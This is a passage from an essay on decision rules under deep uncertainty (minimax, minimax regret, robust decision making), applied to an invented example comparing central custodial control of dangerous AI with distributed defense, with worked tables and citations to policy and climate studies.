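| *p* from 0.001 to 0.25, *q* from 0.05 to 0.30 | 32.5 | 35 | 35.9 |
| Any *p* and any *q* | 100 | 70 | 75 |

The rule is the same as minimizing expected harm when there is a single pair of values. It gives the same worst losses as minimax when the probabilities have no limits. With the illustrative ranges, it picks central control, reversing the minimax choice even though the losses in the table of states are unchanged. Correlation between the failures would move the mixed design's figure to between 35 and 36.25, which is still too high to beat central control.

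Only the upper bounds matter to this result. Raising the lower end of the range for *p* from 0.001 to 0.20 would change nothing, but raising the upper end from 0.25 to 0.28 would make distributed defense the better choice. Manski shows the same pattern for two medical treatments whose average benefits are known only within limits. A planner using maximin picks the treatment whose lower limit is higher, however good the other might turn out to be. So two advisers whose best guesses for *p* are 0.01 and 0.20 should reach the same decision if they agree that *p* can't exceed 0.25. They need security experts to provide a defensible upper bound rather than a better point estimate, which wouldn't help them decide.

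A ceiling of 0.25 would be hard to defend on the public evidence. The illustrative record of 20 clean lab-years is consistent with a ten-year chance of theft as high as about 80 percent. With that as the ceiling, central control's worst expected harm is about 82, more than distributed defense can cause. Bringing the ceiling for theft alone below 0.28 would take about 92 lab-years with no theft, detected or not. The invented panel that gave compromise a Plausibility of 0.65 would also favor distributed defense, unless *q* could be as high as 0.97.

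Far-fetched possibilities are still a problem, though less so than under minimax. The blog post *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* connects this kind of rule to the One Percent Doctrine, the view attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty. The comparison is only partly fair, because if the highest credible value of *p* is 0.01, the worst expected harm of central control is 10.9, whereas treating compromise as certain would give 100. But the post is right that one pessimistic view in the set can determine the choice. Adding ten optimistic experts to the panel would not change the result unless they persuaded everyone to discard the pessimist's estimate.

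### Worst cases in arguments for AI treaties

Recent arguments for international limits on AI rely on worst-case reasoning, though not always by name. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the precautionary principle began in environmental law and has since spread to public health and dangerous technologies. It argues that because scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, the principle could in theory require states to regulate that threat. Opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason not to regulate.

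Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have drafted a treaty that would ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, the draft also bans activities that materially advance toward it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the decision whether to sign as a test case for its method of checking what decision-makers understand. It lists extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign and continuing development. A nation that wrongly halts loses the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind countries that don't comply.

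A government that compared only these worst outcomes would sign. But Rawls's condition about small gains is doubtful here, since Barrett and colleagues mention that signing might delay a cure for cancer by many years. They also point out that the argument for the treaty leaves out other routes to catastrophe, including human malice and the erosion of institutions. These could also lead the officials who enforce a ban to abuse their power, so a government that included them would find that signing has a serious worst case too.

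The worst-case argument for a ban does not by itself support a custodian. If a ban works, nobody has a superintelligent system to steal or capture. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would keep developing advanced AI itself, so it would create the capability that produces the loss of 100 if compromised.

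## Minimax regret: choosing by the largest avoidable loss

In the running example, minimax ranks distributed defense above the mixed design because it loses five points less when the custodian and the defenses both fail (70 rather than 75). The two arrangements differ far more when only one of them fails, by 35 points in one case and 25 in the other, but those differences don't affect the ranking.

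Leonard Savage criticized this pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book on minimax. He suggested asking how much of a loss the decision-maker could have avoided by choosing differently. Economists call this avoidable part of the loss *regret*.

### Savage's rule

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, state the rule formally. Their paper concerns missing data, such as unanswered survey questions, and whether AI will handle it better than people do. It does not discuss who should control AI, but the rule applies to any choice with a list of options *C* and a list of states *S*. Written in losses, it is

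min over *c* in *C* of {max over *s* in *S* of [*L*(*c*, *s*) − min over *d* in *C* of *L*(*d*, *s*)]}

To apply minimax regret, an analyst finds the lowest loss that any option achieves in each state and subtracts it from every option's loss in that state. The results are the regrets. The analyst then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In state 2 of the running example, where only the custodian fails, distributed defense has the lowest loss, 20. Central control loses 100 there, so its regret is 80. The mixed design loses 55, so its regret is 35. The same subtraction in every state gives this table.

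| State | Lowest loss available | Regret of central control | Regret of distributed defense | Regret of mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Custodian sound, defenses hold | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Custodian compromised, defenses hold | 20 | 80 | 0 | 35 |
| 3. Custodian sound, defenses fail | 10 | 0 | 60 | 35 |
| 4. Custodian compromised, defenses fail | 70 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Largest regret | | 80 | 60 | 35 |

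The mixed design is the minimax regret choice because its loss is never far from the lowest, although it isn't the lowest in any state. This result can hold under fairly large changes to the invented numbers. The mixed design has a smaller maximum regret than distributed defense as long as it loses less than 80 when only the custodian fails and less than 70 when only the defenses fail.

### Costs that no choice can change

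Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of power stations and flood defenses often prefer regret to minimax. Some costs depend on how the future turns out but not on the plan. If Britain switches to hydrogen heating, for example, it will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever generating capacity it has built. Minimax counts that cost, so a guess about hydrogen infrastructure could determine how many power stations to build. Regret cancels the cost because it is the same under every plan.

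The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose state 3 also brings a recession that costs 10 points under every arrangement. The worst loss under distributed defense rises from 70 to 80, so minimax switches to the mixed design, whose worst loss is still 75. The regrets don't change, because the recession adds the same loss to every arrangement.

To test whether minimax regret also does better on average, Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimized expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret came close to the best possible result without using the probabilities. However, the test somewhat favors minimax regret because it judges the rules by their average cost over equally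 likely scenarios, and people use these rules when they don't know the probabilities.

### Manski's case for the rule

The economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret for public decisions because it measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one. He mainly contrasts it with the approach used in medical trials, where researchers usually adopt a new treatment only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better than the old one. By convention, they allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement. Manski objects that treating the two errors so differently has no basis in the theory, and that the test ignores how much harm each error does. The regret of a rule based on data is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice, and this treats both kinds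 of error alike.

The earlier plan of building a custodian only if it passes an audit that catches 99 percent of bad ones lost by 0.3 under minimax. Under minimax regret, it beats all three arrangements by a wide margin, because its largest regret is only 0.8, a 1 percent chance of error multiplied by 80 points of avoidable loss. Even if the audit caught only 57 percent of bad custodians, the plan's largest regret would be about 34, slightly below the mixed design's 35.

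Nobody knows what share of future captures and abuses an audit would catch. If the share could be zero, the plan's largest regret is 80 again. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study a simpler problem of this kind, in which a person learns from evidence of unknown quality. A person using a worst-case rule assumes the evidence is worthless and ignores it, while a person using minimax regret gives it some weight.

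Suppose an official thinks a custodian is equally likely to be sound or unsound, then receives one favorable report. The report's source could be anything from useless to always right. The official should put the chance that the custodian is sound at 50 percent if the source is useless and 100 percent if it is always right. Che and colleagues measure error by its square, and the belief that minimizes the largest possible regret is 75 percent, halfway between the two. This seems a more sensible response to a doubtful audit than ignoring it or trusting it completely.

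### Regret when the probabilities have limits

An official who can defend a range for each probability can measure regret in expected harm. Suppose again that *p*, the chance that the custodian is compromised, lies between 0.001 and 0.25, and that *q*, the chance that dispersed defenses fail, lies between 0.05 and 0.30. The largest regrets occur at the ends of these ranges. The table assumes the two failures are independent.

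| *p* | *q* | Regret of central control | Regret of distributed defense | Regret of mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0 | 24.9 | 17.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Largest regret | | 10 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Central control now has the smallest maximum regret. Choosing it could add at most 10 points of expected harm compared with the best alternative, while choosing distributed defense could add as many as 24.9. The mixed design drops to second place because its advantage was protection when one side was certain to fail, and under these ranges neither side is.

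Minimizing the worst expected harm over the same ranges also favors central control, but that rule uses only the upper limits, while the regret rule uses the lower limits too. If new evidence raised the lowest credible value of *p* from 0.001 to 0.15, the mixed design would have the lowest maximum regret, at 9.0. If the evidence raised it to 0.20, distributed defense would have the lowest, at 7.0, slightly below the mixed design's 7.4. This sensitivity to the lower limits is an advantage, since proof that a custodian is at least moderately risky should count against building one.

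The choice also depends on the upper limit of *p*, which is hard to establish. With the other limits unchanged, minimax regret favors central control if the upper limit is at most about 0.33, the mixed design if it is between 0.33 and about 0.75, and distributed defense if it is higher. The illustrative record of 20 laboratory-years without a theft was compatible with a ten-year risk of about 80 percent. An official who accepted that as the upper limit would choose distributed defense, but only narrowly. Its largest regret would be 24.9, compared with 26.6 for the mixed design.

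All three arrangements can therefore win, depending on which values the official considers credible. Dominitz and Manski warn against two mistakes in choosing these values. One is "incredible certitude", a strong belief with no credible foundation, which leads people to leave out states that could occur. An official would make this mistake by taking a custodian's own estimate of 2 percent as fact. The other is to disregard credible information and treat almost anything as possible, which they suggest calling nihilism. An example would be allowing *p* to be anything up to 1 despite solid evidence that it was below 0.3. Dominitz and Manski admit that they have no precise definition of "credible", so their warning can be hard to apply.

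### Diversification

Minimax regret often favors a combination of options over any one of them. Take again Manski's planner, who knows the average benefits of two medical treatments, A and B, only within limits. If everyone must receive the same treatment, the rule picks the one with the higher midpoint between its limits. If the planner can divide the patients, it gives B to the share

(*U*_B − *L*_A) / [(*U*_B − *L*_A) + (*U*_A − *L*_B)]

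where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits. The numerator is the most that patients could lose if the planner gave everyone A and B was better. The other term in the denominator is the most they could lose from the opposite mistake. The larger the possible loss from relying on A, the more patients receive B. Minimax would still give everyone the same treatment.

Suppose a government could blend central control and distributed defense in the same way, so that a blend's loss in each state was the weighted average of their losses. The largest regret is 80 for central control alone and 60 for distributed defense alone. The blend with the smallest maximum regret therefore gives distributed defense a share of 80/(80 + 60), or 4/7. Its regret would be 3/7 of 80 if only the custodian failed and 4/7 of 60 if only the defenses failed. Both are about 34, slightly below the mixed design's 35. With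 the ranges for *p* and *q* given above, distributed defense's share falls to about 29 percent and the largest regret to 7.1.

Choosing an arrangement with a weighted coin would produce the same averages, but society would end up with only one arrangement and could still face a regret of 80 or 60. Dividing patients between treatments is different because some of them receive the better one.

### Whether control of AI is divisible

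Manski's example assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's health. That assumption doesn't hold for control of AI. If a government gave a model that can design pathogens to four laboratories out of every seven, an attacker would need to steal it from only one, and the resulting epidemic would also reach people who lived near the other three. Confining a capability to fewer places may reduce the chance of theft, but it doesn't reduce the harm in proportion.

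In the worst case, a blend has the weaknesses of both arrangements. If its central part is compromised, the loss is the full 100, and if its dispersed defenses fail, the loss is the full 70. Its largest regret is then 80, no better than central control's, so minimax regret favors distributed defense, whose largest regret is 60.

The assumption matters for the mixed design too. In the table of losses, the mixed design loses 55 when only the custodian fails and 45 when only the defenses fail, close to the 60 and 40 of an even blend. So the example already includes the assumption that having several custodians would limit the damage if one failed. If the failure of any one custodian could cause a loss of 80 or more, the mixed design would no longer rank first.

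Some parts of the problem look divisible. A government can split its budget between guarding a custodian and improving hospitals, and each part can do some good without the other. It could also divide control by capability, leaving pathogen design with a custodian while letting tools for finding software flaws spread. But if one model can do both, releasing it for one purpose also releases it for the other, unless safeguards hold. Diversification is therefore a good argument for spending on both kinds of protection, but a weaker one for giving the same dangerous model to both a custodian and the public.

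### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding or removing one option can change the choice between two others. In the running example, the rule picks the mixed design when all three arrangements are available. Suppose the legislature then rules out central control. In state 3, the lowest available loss rises from 10 to 45, so the regret of distributed defense there falls from 60 to 25. The mixed design still has a regret of 35 in state 2. Minimax regret now picks distributed defense, even though the losses under both remaining arrangements are the same as before.

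Adding an option that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Consider an example that leaves out the mixed design and raises the loss from a failure of distributed defenses from 70 to 85. The added option loses 0 when only the defenses fail and 100 in every other state.

| | Central control | Distributed defense | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in states 1 to 4 | 10, 100, 10, 100 | 20, 20, 85, 85 | 100, 100, 0, 100 |
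| Largest regret without the added option | 80 | 75 | |
| Largest regret with the added option | 80 | 85 | 90 |

Adding the option changes the rule's choice from distributed defense to central control, because it lowers the smallest loss in state 3 from 10 to 0 and so raises the regret of distributed defense there from 75 to 85.

Anderson and Zachary point out that bidders can exploit this. A firm competing for a public contract could submit a second bid that it doesn't expect to win, just to make a rival's bid look worse. Supporters of a custodian could likewise propose a plan that works very well in one state and very badly in the others. If losses had no lower limit, any option that beat all the others in some state could be made to win. Someone would only have to add a plan that did far better still in that state and badly elsewhere.

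In the running example, losses cannot go below 0, which limits how much an added option can raise the regret of the others. With the original failure loss of 70, no added option could make central control beat distributed defense, because the regret of distributed defense could never exceed 70 and central control's is already 80. But an added option could still displace the mixed design. For example, an option that lost 0 when both failures occurred and 100 otherwise would raise the largest regret to 75 for the mixed design and 70 for distributed defense.

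Comparing the options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because minimax regret can rank them in a circle. Suppose that in three states option A loses 0, 20 and 10, option B loses 10, 0 and 20, and option C loses 20, 10 and 0. Between A and B, the largest regret is 20 for A and 10 for B, so B wins. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C. An official who compared two options and then compared the winner with the third would choose whichever option was considered last.

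*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimizes regret finds three of four actions equally good. Removing one of those three leaves only one of the other two acceptable, so no fixed ranking of the actions can explain both choices. Minimizing the worst expected harm avoids this problem because each option's score depends only on that option.

### What each rule gives up

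The mathematician John Milnor began the formal comparison of these rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), where he studied which reasonable-sounding conditions each rule satisfies. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) state several such conditions in plain terms. Four of them show the main differences between minimax, minimax regret and treating every state as equally likely.

| Condition | Minimax | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
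|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose an option that is worse than another in every state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same cost to every option in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an option does not reorder the others | Yes | No | Yes |

Each rule fails one of the four conditions. Defenders of minimax regret can say that it must depend on the menu of options to meet the other three.

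*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) later made this trade-off more precise by comparing the conditions behind several decision rules. One condition, independence, requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and some third option is better than the same toss between B and that option. Minimax regret satisfies independence, but its rankings depend on the menu of options. Minimizing the worst expected harm avoids that dependence but can violate independence. Expected utility satisfies independence and doesn't depend on the menu, but it requires a single probability distribution.

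Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, gives conditions that lead to the regret rule. According to Anderson and Zachary, there are eight, and two of them replace the requirement that adding an option never affect the choice among the others. Under the first, if no existing option's outcome depends on the state, a new option can change the choice only if it is itself chosen. Under the second, a new option cannot change the choice if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good, even if that existing option differs from state to state.

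The second of these conditions limits the objection. Marketers sometimes add an inferior product to make another look attractive, which psychologists call the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret can't produce this effect. An option that is worse than another in every state doesn't lower the best available loss in any state, so the other options' regrets stay the same. The option added in the table above does change their regrets, because it is better than all of them in state 3.

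Stoye regards choices that depend on the menu as evidence that a person faces unknown odds. Someone with a single set of probabilities would never make such choices, because minimizing expected regret gives the same choice as minimizing expected loss. This helps explain the behavior but doesn't fully justify it. For example, a legislature would have trouble explaining to voters that it had abandoned the mixed design because central control was no longer available.

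Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's conditions single out minimax only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap, and that the result for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. If everything that could happen in some states is worse than anything in the others, the conditions no longer rule out ignoring the bad states. Human extinction might be such a state, so the conditions may give less guidance where the danger is greatest. Minimax regret may also favor one plan before an audit and a different one once the results arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives conditions for a version of minimax regret that avoids such reversals.

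### A climate study with 100 models

A large recent application comes from climate policy, where economists disagree about which model to trust. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the economic damage from warming, which gives 100 models in total.

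For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that maximized expected welfare, which produced 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy in every model, 10,000 pairings in all. A policy's regret in a model was how much less welfare it produced there than that model's best policy. They assigned probabilities to uncertain numbers within a model but not to the models themselves.

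The minimax regret policy reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80 percent of the candidates take longer, and 30 percent don't get there until after 2100. A policy that maximized expected welfare, with all 100 models treated as equally likely, would reach zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret policy. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and doesn't exceed 2.6°C in any model. Across all 10,000 pairings of a policy with a model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

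Rennels and colleagues explain the result by noting that emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than a model's best policy causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount less, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output only in the year it happens. Minimizing average regret also leads to zero emissions by 2050, so the fast cuts aren't only a result of focusing on the worst case.

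The design deals well with dependence on the menu because each model's best policy is already among the candidates, so nobody could change the result by proposing a plan that does very well in one model. An analyst comparing arrangements for AI could similarly find the best possible arrangement for each state before calculating regrets.

But the answer still depends on which models the list includes. Only two sets of assumptions cover the cost of cutting emissions. Both come from the same earlier model and differ mainly in when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide becomes possible. Higher cost estimates might have raised the regret from cutting too fast. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses the amounts of *n* things, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer, whether the planner minimizes the largest cost or the largest regret. In the blend of central control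 and distributed defense, the planner chooses only the share, and states 2 and 3 alone fix it at 4/7.

The policies in the climate study also cannot change as people learn more. This limitation may matter even more for AI, because a government could tighten control after a near miss but might never be able to recall a model it had already released.

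## Robust decision making: testing strategies across many futures

The policies in the climate study by Rennels and colleagues stayed the same however the future unfolded. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for designing policies that can adapt. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND around 2000 for decisions under *deep uncertainty*, where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are or how to value the outcomes. Analysts simulate each candidate strategy in many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and use those failures to design better strategies.

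Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the coming battle. The supporters declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions, and the skeptics wondered what such insight could be worth. In RDM, a model is useful because it can show which assumptions a plan depends on, even if nobody trusts its forecasts. Bankes called this use *exploratory modeling*. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as improving decisions under deep uncertainty rather than improving predictions.

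### How an RDM study works

An early study from 2000 by David Robalino and Lempert shows the steps. They asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize low-carbon technology.

The analysts first frame the choice with the people who have to make it. They identify the available actions, the facts nobody is sure of, the measures of success, and a model that connects the three. Robalino and Lempert, for example, compared taxes, subsidies and a combination of both, using a model of energy users who choose between technologies and learn from one another's experience.

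Next, the computer runs every strategy in every future. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, too many to try every combination, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations that differed from one another as much as possible. All of them reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

The analysts then look for the conditions under which a strategy fails, a step called *scenario discovery*. They mark each run as a pass or a failure against a set standard, then use an algorithm to find a short description of the failures. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box, meaning a range of values for each uncertain input, that contains all the runs. It repeatedly trims the thin slice whose removal leaves the highest concentration of failures. The final box can be read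 as a statement such as "the plan fails when demand grows quickly and rainfall drops". A good box contains most of the failures and few passes, but excluding more passes usually means excluding some failures too.

Robalino and Lempert worked before these algorithms were available and used a statistical search to find the five inputs that mattered most. They scored each strategy by its regret. Taxes alone did best if new technologies spread easily and climate damage was low. In other futures the combination did better, and even when taxes alone did best, the combination was never far behind.

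Analysts use the failures to revise the strategies, then test them again. Finally, they show decision-makers what they would give up by choosing each strategy. Robalino and Lempert drew a map with the chance of high climate damage on one axis and the chance that technology markets work poorly on the other. The map showed which policy was better at each point, so readers could find the better policy given their own beliefs about those chances. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search the inputs they had set aside for futures that would overturn the conclusion, and found none.

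### The running example over the whole square

In the running example, a future is a pair of values for *p*, the chance that the custodian is compromised, and *q*, the chance that distributed defense fails. If both can range from 0 to 1, the possible pairs fill a square. Suppose an arrangement passes in a future if its expected harm there is at or below a chosen limit. As before, expected harm is 10 + 90*p* for central control and 20 + 50*q* for distributed defense. For the mixed design, it is 20 + 35*p* + 25*q* − 5*pq* if the two failures are independent.

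The table gives the share of the square in which each arrangement passes.

| Limit on expected harm | Central control | Distributed defense | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| 40 | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| 50 | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| 60 | 56% | 80% | 82% |
| 70 | 67% | 100% | 98% |

The ranking depends heavily on the limit. The mixed design comes last at a limit of 40 and first at 60. Central control leads only below about 32, because it alone can bring expected harm under 20. To use these shares, a government therefore has to decide how much harm it would accept. It should decide before seeing the table, so that it can't pick the limit that favors the arrangement it already prefers.

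The failure regions are more informative than the shares. At a limit of 40, central control fails whenever the custodian has more than a one-in-three chance of compromise, however good the defenses are. Distributed defense fails whenever the defenses have more than a 40 percent chance of failing, however reliable the custodian would have been. The mixed design can tolerate a 57 percent chance of compromise if the defenses are certain to hold, or an 80 percent chance of the defenses failing if the custodian is certain to stay sound. It is less able to withstand moderate weaknesses in both, and if the two chances are equal, it fails once they exceed about 34 percent.

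At a limit of 60, the mixed design fails only in the corner of the square where both chances are high. When scenario discovery describes that corner with a box, it has to trade off capturing every failure against leaving out passes. The box with *p* above 0.5 and *q* above 0.25 contains every failure, but slightly more than half of the futures in it are passes. Almost every future in the box with both chances above 0.7 is a failure, but that box contains only half of all failures. The first box is better for an official who wants an early warning, and the second is better for one who is about to shut down a program.

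All three arrangements stay under 40 throughout the narrower ranges used earlier, where *p* is at most 0.25 and *q* is at most 0.30. An official who can defend those ranges learns from this test only that all three are acceptable, and needs another reason to choose among them.

### Signposts and changes of course

RDM studies often end with an *adaptive strategy*, which specifies what to do now, which signs to watch (called *signposts*), and what to do if they change. In Robalino and Lempert's study, the carbon tax rose each year but dropped back to its starting level if the economy fell into recession. The subsidy ended when the technology won enough of the market, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years.

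Signposts come from an older RAND method, assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false. For control of AI, the list might begin like this.

| Assumption | Signpost | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian's security keeps up with its attackers | Outside testers get closer to the model weights than they did last time | Stop training stronger models until the gap is closed |
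| Independent bodies can still restrain the custodian | Inspectors lose access, or one faction gains control of the keys | Shut down the datacenters from outside |
| Dispersed defenses work | Hospitals take longer to patch software, or drills detect outbreaks later | Halt further releases of dangerous capabilities |
| Separate custodians would fail separately | Several custodians adopt the same supplier or security software | Require them to use different ones |

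The value of such a plan can be estimated in the example. Suppose a government starts with central control and switches to distributed defense if a signpost gives warning. Assume that 70 percent of the custodians that would be compromised give a warning in time, and that 10 percent of sound ones set off a false alarm. If a compromise is coming, the government loses 20 + 50*q* with a chance of 0.7 and 100 with a chance of 0.3. If the custodian is sound, it loses 20 + 50*q* with a chance of 0.1 and 10 otherwise. The expected harm is then

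11 + 33*p* + 5*q* + 30*pq*

This plan passes in 58 percent of the square at a limit of 40 and 91 percent at a limit of 60. At both limits, that is a larger share than any of the three fixed arrangements achieves. To switch in time, the government would have to build dispersed defenses while it still relied on the custodian. If that made the result 5 points worse in every future, the plan would still pass in 47 percent of the square at a limit of 40.

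The plan's weak point is the assumption that signposts give warning of 70 percent of compromises. If they warned of only a third, the plan would pass in 39 percent of the square at a limit of 40, slightly less than distributed defense, even with no extra cost. Nobody has a record for estimating the warning rate, so an RDM study would treat it as a third uncertain quantity and test the plan across its whole range too.

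Capture is the hardest case for signposts, because a faction that controls the custodian can falsify test results and keep inspectors out. The response should work without the custodian's cooperation. The kill switches in Forethought's Intelsat plan would, as would Buterin's weekly chip signatures, which also make shutdown the default. For theft, security tests can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, but a warning after the weights have been copied comes too late to get them back.

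False alarms do harm beyond the unnecessary switch. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that they erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed. The plan above would not work in reverse, because a government may be unable to recall a released model.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

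*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) tested robust strategies against the main alternatives in a simple computer model of a lake. Polluting the lake brings benefits, but if pollution passes a threshold, excess nutrients feed algae that choke other life (eutrophication), and the lake may never recover. The decision-maker does not know where the threshold is.

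They compared five approaches. One maximized expected utility and another followed the precautionary principle. The other three were robust, each in a different sense:

- giving up some performance under the best-guess probabilities in return for less sensitivity to wrong assumptions
- doing well enough over a wide range of futures
- keeping options open

The three robust approaches identified similar strategies, so the choice among RDM's several definitions of robustness hardly mattered in this case. That is reassuring, because critics can fairly ask which definition an analyst should use. Lempert and Collins also concluded that the robust approaches capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options rich enough.

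A later study of a similar lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the strategy chosen to maximize expected utility performed much worse once its assumptions no longer held. This supports the case against relying on a single best guess, but the result is partly due to the test's design, since a strategy tuned to one set of probabilities will usually score worse under others.

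The condition about options matters most for AI. If the government can only choose between central control and distributed defense, RDM has little advantage over an ordinary comparison. It becomes useful when the government can also switch arrangements or spread the risk between several custodians. The lake is also an easier problem than AI because, unlike a thief, it does not adapt to the people watching it.

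### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

RDM's developers often present it as a way to explore a decision rather than to pick the best option, but they also recommend strategies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Philosophers call this rule *robust satisficing*, from Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. Info-gap theory uses a similar idea, and *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) discusses a study by Hall, Lempert and colleagues that compared it with RDM on climate policy.

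In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing as a decision rule. They see its main attraction as protection against a wrong best guess. A policy that is optimal under one set of probabilities could be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Minimizing the worst expected harm guards against this, but the choice then depends only on the most pessimistic probabilities, whereas robust satisficing also takes less extreme ones into account.

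An official could instead choose the arrangement that is best in the most futures, rather than one that is good enough across many. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed a rule like this in the 1960s, and RDM's developers cite it as an inspiration. Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing against it with an analogy to elections. If each set of probabilities is a voter, Starr's rule is like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters name every candidate they find acceptable.

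Plurality voting can split the vote between similar candidates. In the running example, distributed defense has the lowest expected harm in 57 percent of the square, central control in 37 percent and the mixed design in 6 percent. If officials divide distributed defense into two nearly identical versions, each slightly better than the other in half of that 57 percent, each version is best in about 29 percent of the square. Central control then wins, although it has not changed. Under approval voting with a limit of 60, both versions still pass in about 80 percent of the square.

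The mixed design is best in only 6 percent of the square, but at a limit of 60 it passes more often than either alternative. Someone who wants to avoid a very bad arrangement might well choose it, even though anyone looking for the best one hardly ever would.

The protection against vote-splitting depends on a fixed limit. RDM studies often call a strategy good enough if its regret is small, but regret depends on which other strategies are available. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in the working-paper version of *Tough enough?*, argue for a fixed limit instead, especially where the danger is a global catastrophe. If runaway warming were going to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no strategy would have large regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. RDM's developers defend the use of regret by saying that leaders want choices that will not look foolish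 in hindsight. That describes leaders' motives well, but it seems a poor reason to treat a catastrophe as acceptable whenever the alternatives were nearly as bad.

A fixed limit has its own weakness because it ignores how far an arrangement's expected harm is above or below it. At a limit of 60, an expected harm of 61 counts the same as one of 100, and 59 counts the same as 10. The shares in the table therefore do not show that central control has an expected harm of 100 if compromise is certain, while the mixed design's never exceeds 75. Analysts can reduce this problem by reporting several limits, as the table does.

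We do not yet know from experience whether the rule works. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM is a recent method for decisions whose effects will take decades to appear, so its defenders have to rely mainly on arguments about what makes a rule reasonable. They do not claim to have settled those arguments. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but other voting methods that need no limit might be better still.

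### The uniform prior objection

Distributed defense passes in 40 percent of the square and central control in 33 percent. These percentages are areas, so they give equal weight to equal patches of the square. This looks like a *uniform prior*, a starting belief that every pair of values is equally likely. RDM was supposed to avoid probabilities that nobody can defend, but the table of passes seems to rely on them.

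The results depend heavily on how analysts sample *p*, and three analysts could reasonably do so in different ways. At a limit of 40, central control passes when *p* is at most one third.

| How the analyst spreads the futures | Share in which central control passes |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the ten-year chance of compromise, from 0 to 1 | 33% |
| Evenly over the annual chance, from 0 to 1, compounded for ten years | 4% |
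| Evenly over orders of magnitude of the ten-year chance, from 0.001 to 1 | 84% |

If the analysts sample *q* evenly, distributed defense passes in 40 percent of futures in all three cases. So the second analyst would find it far ahead of central control and the third far behind, although they agree about every loss in the example and no evidence favors one analyst over the other.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that a measure of size is a probability only if exactly one item in the set is the true one. An official with very poor evidence might have no single correct value of *p* to find. On this view, the official should respond to poor evidence by adopting a range of values, which as a whole represents the official's belief. The share of the range that favors an arrangement would then not show how likely any value is.

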